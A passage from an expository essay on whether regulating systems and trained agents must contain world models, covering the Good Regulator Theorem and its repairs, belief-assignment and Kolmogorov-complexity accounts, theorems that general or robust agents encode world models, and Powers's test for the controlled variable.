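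Thobani's main proposal is that an agent must *use* the model. The model's variables have to make predictions about the world that guide the agent's behaviour and help explain its success. This excludes the rock and the clocks, because nothing else depends on their states. Whether it excludes the spring depends on what counts as use. The easiest test for use is to alter the internal state and see whether the plant responds as if the world had changed. The spring passes this test, because when it is a centimetre shorter it pushes the frame up equally hard whether the ground or someone's hand shortened it. Thobani would say that the spring's length isn't a prediction, so there is nothing to use. This seems right, but applying it requires a way to tell predictions from other causes of behaviour, and Thobani leaves the details to future work. Testing whether the system can run without input is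 a reasonable substitute, because a state that only registers the present force can't continue the signal when the force stops.

The linear theorem excludes all three. Its controllers receive the error and drive it to zero, even after small changes in the plant. The rock and the clocks receive no error signal, and the spring doesn't remove the error, since the frame keeps moving as the ground rises and falls. But trained networks meet the linear theorem's conditions only approximately, if at all.

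| Added condition | Spring | Rock | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groupings fixed in advance | Passes | Fails, unless even and odd times are a permitted reading | Pass |
| Runs without input | Fails | Passes | Pass |
| Match returns after a disturbance | Passes | Fails | Fail |
| Altering the state affects the plant | Passes | Fails | Fail |
| Linear theorem's conditions | Fails | Fails | Fail |

The most practical test for a nonlinear network requires that the model can run without input and that altering the model affects the plant. Neither condition is enough alone, but together they exclude the spring, the rock and the clocks.

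Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a system pursues anything. Whether it does also depends on who chooses the target set and when. Virgo and colleagues count a system as a good regulator if, from at least one starting state, it keeps the joint state within a set that an observer has chosen. A doorstop qualifies. Under their theorem, it can be assigned a belief about its surroundings, but because it has only one state, the belief never changes. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They call the difference *intertwinedness*, which is how far success depends on feedback between the agent's state and the environment's. They don't yet have a measure of it.

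A heating timer shows why intertwinedness matters. Suppose the timer corrects itself by radio signal every night and turns on a heater at six each morning. It runs without input during the day and returns to the correct time if someone moves its hands. Moving the hands also affects the room's temperature. The timer contains and uses a real model of the time of day. But if someone leaves a window open, the room stays cold and nothing in the timer changes. An investigator could discover this by cooling the room and watching the timer, but not by examining its model of the time.

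## Can a system regulate well without a model?

The heating timer contains a model but does not regulate the room. A test for goals could also go wrong in the opposite way, by looking for a model in a system that regulates well without one. The Good Regulator Theorem, which Thobani criticised with the example of the golf green, seems to rule out such systems. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) conclude from the theorem that regulators must contain models, and that this applies to the brain insofar as it keeps its owner alive.

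### What the 1970 theorem proves

The theorem is about a single choice. A system is in a random state $S$, the regulator sees $S$ and picks an action $R$, and the two together fix an outcome $Z = \psi(R,S)$. Conant and Ashby consider three measures of success: whether the outcome belongs to a set of good outcomes, whether its root-mean-square is small, and whether its entropy is small. They choose entropy because it also covers outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. The entropy is

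$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

The entropy of the outcomes is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more varied, regardless of which outcomes occur. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which counts as excellent regulation by this measure.

The same post illustrates the proof with a system that has three equally likely states. Suppose the regulator always produces outcome $z_1$ in two of them. In the third, action $r_1$ leads to $z_1$ and $r_2$ leads to $z_3$, and the regulator chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. Then $z_1$ has probability 5/6 and $z_3$ has probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always picks $r_1$ instead, the entropy falls to zero. In general, moving probability from a less likely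 outcome to a more likely one lowers the entropy, so a regulator that achieves minimal entropy never randomizes between different outcomes in the same state.

An optimal regulator may still choose at random between two actions that have the same outcome. Conant and Ashby call this "unnecessarily complex" and replace the random choice with a fixed one, which doesn't change the entropy of the outcomes. Once they have done this for every state, the action is a function of the state, $R = h(S)$, and they count any such function as a model.

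The coin-tossing regulator is just as successful, and its action is not a function of the state, so the title is false even by the paper's own definitions. Conant and Ashby concede this in a comment after the proof. John Baez and John Wentworth noted the gap in blog posts, and Thobani gives the exact result, which is that if a good regulator exists, then some good regulator is a function of the system's state. Thobani also doubts that the regulator without the coin toss is always simpler, since removing noise from a device can take extra work.

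For trained networks, the larger problem is that the theorem's conclusion is so weak. Any network without randomness that reads $S$ and outputs $R$ computes a function of $S$ even before training, when it regulates nothing. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) finds little direct use for the theorem in work on neural networks, because its premises are unlikely to hold in practice. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still accepts the strong reading, that regulation requires an internal model, and gives the example of a thermostat that contains a model of room temperature. A reader commenting on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* argues instead that a thermostat regulates a room without modelling anything. They differ over the meaning of "model" rather than over how thermostats work.

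### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, first drops the assumption that the regulator sees the whole state $S$. The regulator now sees only some data $X$ and maximises expected utility. If two values of $X$ give the same probabilities for $S$, the same actions are optimal for both. The simplest optimal regulator therefore acts as if it calculated the *posterior* $P(S \mid X)$, the probabilities for the state given the data, and chose its action from the posterior alone. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the corresponding result for entropy. It also warns that these results concern only inputs and outputs. A table that lists an action for each value of $X$ would satisfy them without calculating any probabilities.

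Wentworth adds a delay in order to reach a conclusion about the regulator's internal structure. The regulator receives $X$, stores a record $M$, then receives further data $Y$ and must act using only $M$ and $Y$. For example, a greenhouse controller takes a weather reading in the evening and is told only at midnight which crop is inside. Heating costs 3, and frost destroys an unheated crop. The evening reading indicates a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of frost.

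For a crop worth 10, the expected loss without heating is 2, 5 or 8 when the chance of frost is 20%, 50% or 80%, so the controller should heat at 50% and 80%. If it protects only this crop, its record needs two values. For a crop worth 5, the expected losses are 1, 2.5 and 4, so it should heat only at 80%. If either crop may be there at midnight, the controller needs a record with three values, one for each chance of frost.

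Wentworth's general condition is that for any two different posteriors, the best decisions differ for some value of $Y$. An optimal regulator must then store different records for different posteriors. If it also stores as little information as possible, it stores the same record whenever the posterior is the same, so the record $M$ matches the posterior one-to-one.

This is an advance on the 1970 theorem because $M$ is inside the regulator. In a recurrent network, $M$ is the state carried from one step to the next. Ordinary training does not force a network to store as little as possible, but the proof needs that condition only to show that $M$ contains nothing extra. The posterior can still be computed from $M$ without it. The requirement of optimal decisions is harder to relax, and the result also depends on the regulator facing many different decisions. The result concerns a stored summary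 of the evidence, which need not be able to generate a disturbance as an oscillator does.

### Robots that react

Researchers in robotics and artificial life have long known of useful behaviour with no obvious model behind it. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary vehicles with two light sensors and two driven wheels. In one, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. If a lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel turns faster, and the vehicle turns towards the lamp. In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks built robots at MIT from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, which responded directly to the sensors instead of using a central map. Randall Beer used simulated evolution to produce small recurrent networks that moved an agent from side to side so that it caught falling circles and avoided falling diamonds.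 Beer explained this skill by how the network, body and object changed together.

Braitenberg's vehicle is simple enough to compare with the internal model principle. Let $e$ be the angle between the vehicle's heading and the direction of a distant lamp, and suppose that the vehicle turns by 2 degrees per second for each degree of error. For a lamp that stays still,

$$\dot{e} = -2e$$

and the error goes to zero. The wiring has no memory, but the vehicle's heading is the running total of all its turns, so the body works as an integrator. This is the same arrangement as the cart without a spring, in which the plant supplied the model of a constant position. If the lamp circles the vehicle at 10 degrees per second, the vehicle lags behind it by 5 degrees for as long as the lamp keeps moving. If one wheel is slightly larger and pulls the vehicle round by 4 degrees per second, the heading is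 permanently 2 degrees off.

The vehicle therefore has zero error only where its body already supplies the model. Someone who examined only the wiring would find no model, but would be wrong to infer that the vehicle cannot head for a lamp. Beer's agents and Brooks's robots are harder to assess because their tasks involve events, such as catching an object or avoiding a collision, and the internal model principle does not cover events.

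### Good regulation outside the control theorem

Some error is acceptable in many tasks. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat with a *deadband*, which switches the heater on below one temperature and off above a higher one. The room temperature keeps cycling between the two limits. The thermostat has no integrator and does not achieve exact regulation, but it works well enough for most households.

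Strong feedback can also make the error small without a model, as when a gain of 99 held the room within 0.01 of its target. An investigator can detect this by doubling a constant disturbance. The remaining error doubles under proportional control, whereas an integrator eventually removes the error at either disturbance size. If a network's error is too small to measure under ordinary disturbances, the investigator can try larger ones, as long as the network stays within the range where it responds in the same way.

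A controller that measures the disturbance directly can act before there is any error. Conant and Ashby describe a cow with a thermometer in its brain. When ice-cold air blows past, the brain's temperature rises without falling first, because the skin has already sensed the cold and the body has begun to produce heat. They regard feedback from the error as primitive and argue that it always leaves some variation in the outcome. That is true of unpredictable disturbances, but for a persistent signal from a known class, feedback with an internal model is more reliable than direct measurement, as the example of the room with the unexpectedly strong heater illustrated. The controller that measured the sunshine in that example is a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, because its action is a function of the disturbance. But it has nothing inside that could generate the disturbance, so it is not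 an internal model.

With noise, the best controller may have no use for a model. Suppose the error changes by

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + n_t$$

where a coin toss makes $n_t$ either $+1$ or $-1$. Setting $u_t = -x_t$ leaves a mean squared error of 1. No controller can do better, because it has to act before the toss. Now suppose each disturbance has the same sign as the previous one with probability 0.9. The same rule still leaves an error of 1, but the stronger reaction $u_t = -1.6x_t$ reduces it to about 0.55 without any memory. A controller that works out the last disturbance from its records, and cancels 0.8 of it in advance, reaches the minimum of 0.36. A model is valuable here only for the predictable part of the disturbance, and strong feedback provides much of the same benefit.

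A search for an internal generator would therefore miss many systems that regulate well. It is most likely to succeed when a network must remove nearly all the effect of a predictable disturbance but can neither measure the disturbance directly nor simply react more strongly.

### Beliefs assigned by an observer

Virgo and colleagues approach the reactive robots differently, proving that whenever an agent regulates, an observer can interpret the agent's states as beliefs about the environment. Their theorem needs neither the autonomy condition nor detectability, and it also applies to an organism that regulates its own body temperature.

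They treat the agent and the environment as two connected machines. An agent in state $x$ takes the action $r(x)$. The environment, in state $y$, responds with a new state $y'$ and a sensor value $s$, and the agent then updates its own state:

$$(y', s) = e(y, r(x)), \qquad x' = u(x, s)$$

The observer chooses a *good set* $G$ of joint states $(x,y)$. For a thermostat, $G$ might contain every pair in which the room is between 19 and 25°C. A *regulating set* $R$ is a non-empty subset of $G$ that the system never leaves once inside. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

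Suppose a thermostat has two states, "on" and "off". The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each change, the sensor reads "low" at 20 degrees or below, "high" at 24 or above, and "middle" in between. A low reading switches the heater on, a high reading switches it off, and a middle reading changes nothing. Starting with the heater on at 20 degrees, the room warms to 24, the heater switches off, the room cools to 20, and the cycle repeats. The eight joint states in this cycle form a regulating set.

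The belief assigned to a state $x$ is the set of environment states that accompany it in $R$:

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\}$$

So "on" means the room is at 20, 21, 22 or 23 degrees, and "off" means it is at 21, 22, 23 or 24. Someone who knew only this and how the heater affects the room could use each sensor reading to narrow down the next temperature. Virgo and colleagues call the beliefs consistent if the thermostat's next belief always includes every temperature still possible.

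| State and belief | Reading | Temperatures still possible | Next state and belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, 20–23 | Middle | 21–23 | On, 20–23 |
| On, 20–23 | High | 24 | Off, 21–24 |
| Off, 21–24 | Middle | 21–23 | Off, 21–24 |
| Off, 21–24 | Low | 20 | On, 20–23 |

An agent's next belief may be vaguer than the evidence allows, as long as it never excludes a real possibility. After a high reading, an ideal reasoner would know that the room is at exactly 24 degrees, but a thermostat with two states cannot retain this, so the definition lets agents forget.

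The beliefs update consistently because the system stays in $R$. If $y$ belongs to the belief for $x$, then $(x,y)$ is in $R$, and so is the next pair $(x',y')$. It follows that $y'$ belongs to the belief for $x'$. The argument also works in reverse, so consistent beliefs always define a set that the system never leaves. Virgo and colleagues translate the good set in the same way:

$$\phi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in G\,\}$$

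This is the set of environment states that satisfy the goal when the agent is in state $x$. For the thermostat, it is 19 to 25 degrees in both states. Because $R$ lies inside $G$, every belief lies inside the corresponding goal, so the agent "believes" at each step that its goal is satisfied. The theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can describe it in these terms.

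No regulator can be a counterexample to this theorem, but only because the notion of a model is so broad. The doorstop has a single belief that never changes. Braitenberg's vehicle acts on its latest light readings, so its state has to include them, because in this framework the action depends only on the agent's state. Its belief is the set of lamp positions compatible with those readings. Virgo and colleagues place such agents between the doorstop and the detective. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice that engineers should always begin by building a model.

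The result also depends heavily on the observer. The observer checked the table using a rule about how heating changes the temperature, which the thermostat doesn't store. The observer also chooses the regulating set, and a different set gives different beliefs. The largest one in this example also includes the joint states from which the room enters the cycle without leaving the good set. With that set, "on" means 19 to 24 degrees and "off" means 20 to 25, although the thermostat is unchanged.

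The choice of good set matters even more. A thermostat stuck on "off" in a house that cools to 12°C and stays there is a good regulator for the good set "12 degrees". Virgo and colleagues reply that an interpretation still depends on real patterns in the system's behaviour, and suggest that researchers might compare interpretations numerically or derive an organism's good set from the conditions in which it continues to exist. Until someone develops such a method, researchers can use the theorem only to restate, in terms of beliefs, that a network stays within a set someone has already chosen, not to discover the network's goal. Accounts of agency based on an observer's stance face the same difficulty.

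### Shared information as a model

Ruffini avoids choosing a target by asking whether a regulator makes the world's output easier to describe. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The regulator's success is the difference between the complexity of the output with the regulator off and with it on:

$$\Delta = K(x_{\text{off}}) - K(x_{\text{on}})$$

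To define a model, Ruffini treats the world $W$ and the regulator $R$ as programs and measures the information they share:

$$M(W{:}R) = K(W) + K(R) - K(W,R)$$

A regulator contains a model in Ruffini's sense if describing it together with the system it regulates takes fewer bits than describing them separately, beyond a small technical allowance. The deadband thermostat has a model by this definition, because its rule reflects facts such as that heating warms the room. The regulator doesn't need to contain a copy of the exosystem or store the information in any particular place.

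The main theorem starts from a prior in which each extra bit of a program's length halves its probability. For any pair of programs that could have produced the output seen with the regulator on,

$$P(W,R \mid x_{\text{on}}) \leq C \cdot 2^{M(W:R)-\Delta}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The reason is that a world with a complex output when the regulator is off must itself have a long program. Long programs have low probability, unless the regulator and the world share enough structure for a short joint description. Each bit by which the shared information falls short of $\Delta$ halves the upper limit on the pair's probability.

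Ruffini concludes that a regulator with a large $\Delta$ very probably carries information about its world. This goes further than the inequality, which limits the probability of each pair of regulator and world separately. There may be many pairs with little shared information, and their small probabilities could add up. Ruffini also states that this total probability falls exponentially, but the printed derivation shows only that it stays below a constant, because the number of longer programs can grow as fast as the probability of each one shrinks.

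A mute button shows the difficulty. Suppose a loudspeaker plays a million random bits, and a regulator silences it by holding the button down. The value of $\Delta$ is close to a million, but the regulator's program is very short, so the regulator and loudspeaker can share little information. The theorem assigns this pair a tiny probability even if it is the true one. Ruffini explains that the probability is based only on the output with the regulator on, and a simple world would explain silence better. Someone who has also heard the noise can rule out the simple worlds. The remaining candidates all need about a million bits, so the loudspeaker's complexity no longer makes it less probable than the alternatives.

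Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so Ruffini suggests compressing recordings made with the regulator on and off and comparing the file sizes, with a random regulator as a further control. This would be a convenient way to look for regulated quantities in a trained network before anyone has guessed a target. It would not show that the network contains a substantial model, because the mute button would score almost perfectly without one.

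## Does pursuing many goals require a model of the world?

A mute button needs little information about its loudspeaker because it does only one thing. A taxi driver needs to know far more about a city than someone who always walks home by the same route. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this intuition in *General agents contain world models*. Roughly, if an agent can pursue enough different goals well enough, the probabilities that govern its environment can be worked out from its behaviour. They contrast this with Brooks's view that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of it.

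### Agents that take instructions

The environment in the theorem is a *controlled Markov process* with finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. In the theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities with bounded error.

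The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals put several of these sub-goals in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*, $n$. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps, each with the right outcome, or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

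The agent is a deterministic policy that takes the goal and everything that has happened so far and chooses an action. For every goal of depth $n$ or less, its probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest achievable, where $\delta$ is the agent's *failure rate*. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with $\delta = 0.1$ must succeed at least 72% of the time.

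### Reading a probability from choices

Suppose a door sticks, and opens with probability $p$ when a robot pushes it. An investigator who wants to learn $p$ from the robot's behaviour can set it a goal with two alternatives. The robot can flash its lamp and then push the door ten times, in which case the door must open at most $k$ times. Or it can sound its horn and then push the door ten times, in which case the door must open more than $k$ times. The robot has no influence over how often the door opens, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative, and its first action reveals the choice. For $p = 0.3$, the chances are:

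| $k$ | At most $k$ openings | More than $k$ openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Horn |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Horn |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Horn |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Lamp |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Lamp |

An optimal robot switches from horn to lamp at $k = 3$, the median number of openings. Dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.3. A robot with $\delta = 0.1$ must switch at the same point, because the worse option's chance of success is always below 90% of the better one's. A robot with $\delta = 0.4$ could also switch at $k = 2$, so the investigator might estimate 0.2 instead.

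In general, let $X$ be the number of openings in $m$ pushes and $k^*$ the point at which the agent switches. The limit on the failure rate implies that $P(X \le k^*)$ and $P(X \ge k^*)$ are both at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$. By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, $k^*$ then lies within $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations of the mean, $mp$. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{mp(1-p)}$, so dividing by $m$ gives a maximum error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/(m(1-\delta))}$. Each push adds two sub-goals (push the door, get the outcome) and the opening signal adds one, so $m$ pushes make a goal of depth $n = 2m+1$. In terms of depth, Richens and colleagues put the largest possible error for a transition of probability $p$ at

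$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this bound is about 0.37 at depth 5 (two pushes) and about 0.11 at depth 51 (25 pushes). The guarantee at depth 5 is weak, since guessing 0.5 for every probability is never wrong by more than 0.5.

Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, has the same bound of 0.11 at depth 451. For rare events, however, the error bound can exceed the probability itself. If $p = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound at depth 51 is 0.0067, over six times $p$, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions.

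No such bound exists for agents that are competent only at goals for the very next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind give no information about the size of any single probability. If the agent presses the left button when asked for a coin, the left button is at least as likely as the right to produce one. But the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8, 0.02 and 0.01, or any two equal values from 0 to 1. This agent needs to rank its actions, whereas an agent pursuing the either-or goals has to compare outcomes over many attempts.

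### Recovering a model from trained agents

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on records of between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each length. An algorithm then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. It used simpler questions than the ones in the proof, comparing a run of successes with a run of failures. The average errors were:

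| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More training and deeper questions both reduced the error, but the improvement from depth levelled off. Presumably most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned, which deeper questions can't correct. How good these figures are depends on what the average covers. The paper describes an average over every combination of state, action and outcome. Always guessing zero would then give an error of 0.05, since the probabilities of the 20 outcomes add up to 1. If the average covers only outcomes that can occur, the same guess would give an error of at least 0.2.

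The agents in this experiment built an explicit model from their training data and planned with it. The extraction algorithm didn't have access to that model, so the experiment is a fair test of the method. It isn't evidence that agents trained without an explicit model still learn a model of the world. That claim depends on the proof.

The agents also violated the theorem's main assumption. At every depth, each agent failed completely at some goals, so $\delta$ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extraction still worked because the agents did well on average.

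In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption is unrealistic in general. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect, deterministic policy that acts only on the present state and the goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They conclude that no universal agent exists, but the proof doesn't support such a broad claim. A policy without memory fails for a reason that has little to do with knowledge: if the goal is to press a red button and later, in the same state, a green one, it has to press the same button both times. The theorem of Richens and colleagues allows memory, so it doesn't have this problem. The objection is still a good one in practice, because an agent that achieves 95% of the possible success at each of 100 independent stages achieves only 0.6% overall.

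Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time. An agent might know exactly how a key works and nothing about the far side of the building, and for many tasks this would be enough. For a transition that passes their check, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))$$

In the experiments, this bound was 0.67% at $n = 100$, compared with 5.31% for the earlier bound. The second term doesn't shrink with depth, so for $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$ the bound never falls below about 0.03.

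The check compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so the investigator has to know that probability in advance, for example from a simulator. It shows where the agent can be trusted. In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when sent to write on the paper.

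### Agents that cope with changes in the world

Like the internal model principle, an earlier theorem starts from robustness. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent with one fixed objective in a world that outside interventions can change. They describe the world by a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram of which variables influence which, with a probability for each variable's value given its direct causes. If the agent's decisions remain optimal under a large enough set of interventions, those decisions determine the whole network of causes behind its objective. This holds for almost all such worlds, and the exceptions are finely tuned.

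The method is again to find the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent loses 1 point of utility by carrying an umbrella and 4 by getting wet, so an optimal agent carries one when the chance of rain exceeds 1/4. An investigator tells the agent that someone will make it rain with probability $q$, and that otherwise nobody will interfere with the weather. If the natural chance of rain is $r$, the total chance is $q + (1-q)r$. If the agent starts carrying the umbrella at $q = 0.1$, the total chance at that point is 1/4, so $r = 1/6$. The investigator can then intervene on the clouds to learn how they affect rain, and continue to earlier causes one at a time.

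Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version of the theorem for agents whose decisions fall slightly short of optimal. The error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may disappear from the diagram. They tested this on 1,000 random simulated worlds with two hidden variables. They describe the theorem as a more precise, causal version of the Good Regulator Theorem.

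The theorem requires good decisions straight after a change, without any retraining. The integrator that controlled the room temperature coped with a changed heater without any causal diagram of heaters and sunshine, but it isn't a counterexample, because it got things wrong at first and then corrected itself. The original theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the relevant parts of the world, such as whether to take an umbrella, so it excludes the room, where the heater changes the temperature. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction and applies its results to environments that the agent sees only in part.

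In one respect, coping with changes in the world takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose two gauges on a machine always rise together. An agent that has to bring them to various readings needs to know what each action does to the pair, but not which gauge drives the other. If someone disconnects one of them, the agent needs to know that too. Richens and colleagues argue more generally that transition probabilities usually don't reveal the causal direction between variables that change at the same moment.

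A forum post, *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, objects that the agent in the 2024 theorem learns about each intervention directly, as if through a sensor outside the world, whereas real agents have to notice that something has changed. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that coping with an unannounced change is strictly harder, so any agent that manages it must have learned the causal model too. The reply is correct, but it means the theorem applies to fewer agents, because many changes don't immediately affect what an agent observes, and few agents could respond well to all of them without being told.

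### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never randomises and sees the full state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026) drops both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. For agents that randomise, the proof requires a failure rate below 1/2. An agent that chose between lamp and horn by tossing a fair coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would give no information about the door.

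The bound for such agents is also looser. With $m$ attempts, the maximum error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{m}\,L} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and 25 attempts, this gives about 0.19 instead of 0.11.

The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, and even when every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that an agent can achieve the goals in the proof without knowing where it is. There is no time limit, so after its first action the robot can wander at random and will eventually reach the door and push it as often as necessary. Only its first decision requires knowledge. The goals also refer to the true state of the world, so the robot can succeed without ever finding out that it has.

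The theorem would fail if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, because an agent to which everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes suggests that penalizing slowness might also make the theorem false. Both changes would make the theorem's setting more like a real robot's, so the extension to partial observation is less reassuring than it sounds.

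Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, which makes the assumptions about competence easier to meet. The goals in the original proof combine many alternatives (there are 120 orders in which a door can open exactly three times in ten pushes). With two alternatives, the investigator can offer the robot a choice between one opening and a run of failures. If $p = 0.3$, an optimal robot prefers three failures in a row, which have a probability of 0.34, to one opening, but prefers one opening to four failures, which have a probability of 0.24. From these two choices, the investigator can infer that $p$ is between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer runs, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\log n)/n$, which is eventually faster than in the general bound of Richens and colleagues.

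### Goals as inputs to the proof

Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two older problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Their theorem recovers the world model from a policy and a goal. A test for goals needs inverse reinforcement learning, and the problem is harder when the investigator doesn't know the world model either. For example, a driver who turns left may want to reach the harbour and believe it is on the left, or want to avoid it and believe it is on the right.

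The extraction procedure can give wrong results if the agent is pursuing a goal other than the one it was set. Suppose the robot's only goal is to flash its lamp, and it does so for every $k$. The algorithm would report that the door never opens. In the real world this robot does badly at the goals with small $k$, but it would be a perfect agent in a world where the door is locked. Lu and colleagues prove that whenever a policy performs badly on a set of achievable goals, an investigator can construct different transition probabilities under which the same policy performs well. Richens and colleagues note that the procedure can recover an agent's own model, true or false, if one assumes that its choices are nearly optimal according to that model. But this still assumes that the agent is pursuing the goals it was set.

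Many trained controllers can't be put through the procedure. The network trained to keep a car in its lane has no input for a goal, so it can't be given a choice between two. The theorem also doesn't cover its task, because keeping a quantity on target is a goal about every future step, while the theorem's goals are about reaching something now, next or eventually. The theorem is more relevant to systems that accept a wide range of instructions, whose immediate goals are already known because someone has just typed them in.

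For those systems, the theorem establishes less about internal structure than the word "contain" suggests. *An Illustrated Summary* argues that the 2024 theorem concerns behaviour, whereas having a world model depends on structure, specifically on whether the agent consults a separable part that represents the world. It adds that the recovered model depends on which variables the investigator chose to ask about, while an agent's own model would not. The same objections apply to the 2025 theorem. Richens and colleagues accept the main one, stating that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their claim that no "model-free path" leads to general agents is therefore best read as a claim about the information a policy encodes, which doesn't rule out training an agent without an explicit model.

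A look-up table of first actions would meet the theorem's conditions for the door. It would list horn for $k = 0$, 1 and 2 and lamp from 3 upwards, and would encode the probability 0.3 only in where the list switches from horn to lamp. Richens and colleagues infer that a capable agent must encode a world model in its *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input, because these determine the policy. But the activations for a single goal need only determine a single action. Recovering the probability takes the answers to many goals, which the network produces on separate occasions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the probability can be read from the network at any one moment. The linear internal model principle differs in that it requires a particular pattern in the controller's own law of motion.

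## How do existing methods decide whether a system has a goal?

We can recover a robot's model of a door from its choices only if we know which goals the robot is pursuing. When we don't know a network's goals, we have to find them first, and researchers have proposed several ways to do this. A thermostat and the rock that stays in sync with the waves are useful test cases, because the thermostat regulates something and the rock doesn't.

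### Looking for a missing effect

William Powers, an engineer who applied control theory to psychology, proposed the *test for the controlled variable*. An investigator guesses which quantity a system controls, disturbs that quantity, and works out how much it would change if nothing opposed the disturbance. If the quantity changes much less than that, the investigator looks for the action that cancels the disturbance. Finally, the investigator blocks the system's perception of the quantity, which should end the control.

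When steady sunshine heats the room from earlier, proportional control removes 90% of the expected rise in temperature, and adding an integrator removes all of it. The change in the heater's output accounts for this, and control fails if someone wraps the thermometer in thick insulation. The test therefore identifies the temperature at the thermometer as the controlled quantity.

One variable the rock might control is wave height. An extra half metre of water makes a wave half a metre higher whatever the rock does, so the water has its full expected effect. The rock's position is a trickier candidate, because a gentle push doesn't move the rock. Friction explains this, so the prediction of what would happen without control has to include friction. An investigator who left it out would wrongly conclude that the rock was controlling its position.

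In one tracking experiment of the kind Powers's followers use, a person moves a handle to keep a cursor in place while a computer pushes it around. The person controls the cursor well when they can see it but not the disturbance. When the screen instead shows the exact size of the disturbance but not the cursor, the person could in principle cancel the disturbance perfectly, but they perform at least ten times worse. They need to see the controlled quantity to control it well, much as the room's heater needed feedback when its strength differed from the design.

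A computer demonstration shows why the test needs calculation as well as watching. Five numbers move around a screen, and a control system guides one of them. When the viewer jerks the mouse, all five shift, but the controlled number returns to its path while the others stay displaced. When the viewer moves the mouse slowly, nobody can tell by eye which number is controlled.

Forssell (2013), in *The Experimental Method is Crippling Psychology*, distinguishes the controlled variable from the *perceptual signal* that represents it inside the system. The two can differ, as when a lamp next to the thermostat leaves the rest of the house cold while the thermometer stays on target. The test can therefore show that the thermostat controls the temperature at one spot, not throughout the house. Living Control Systems Publishing promotes the test as a way to study individuals without averaging over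 groups. This suits trained networks, because two networks trained on the same task may control different quantities.

### Agent or device?

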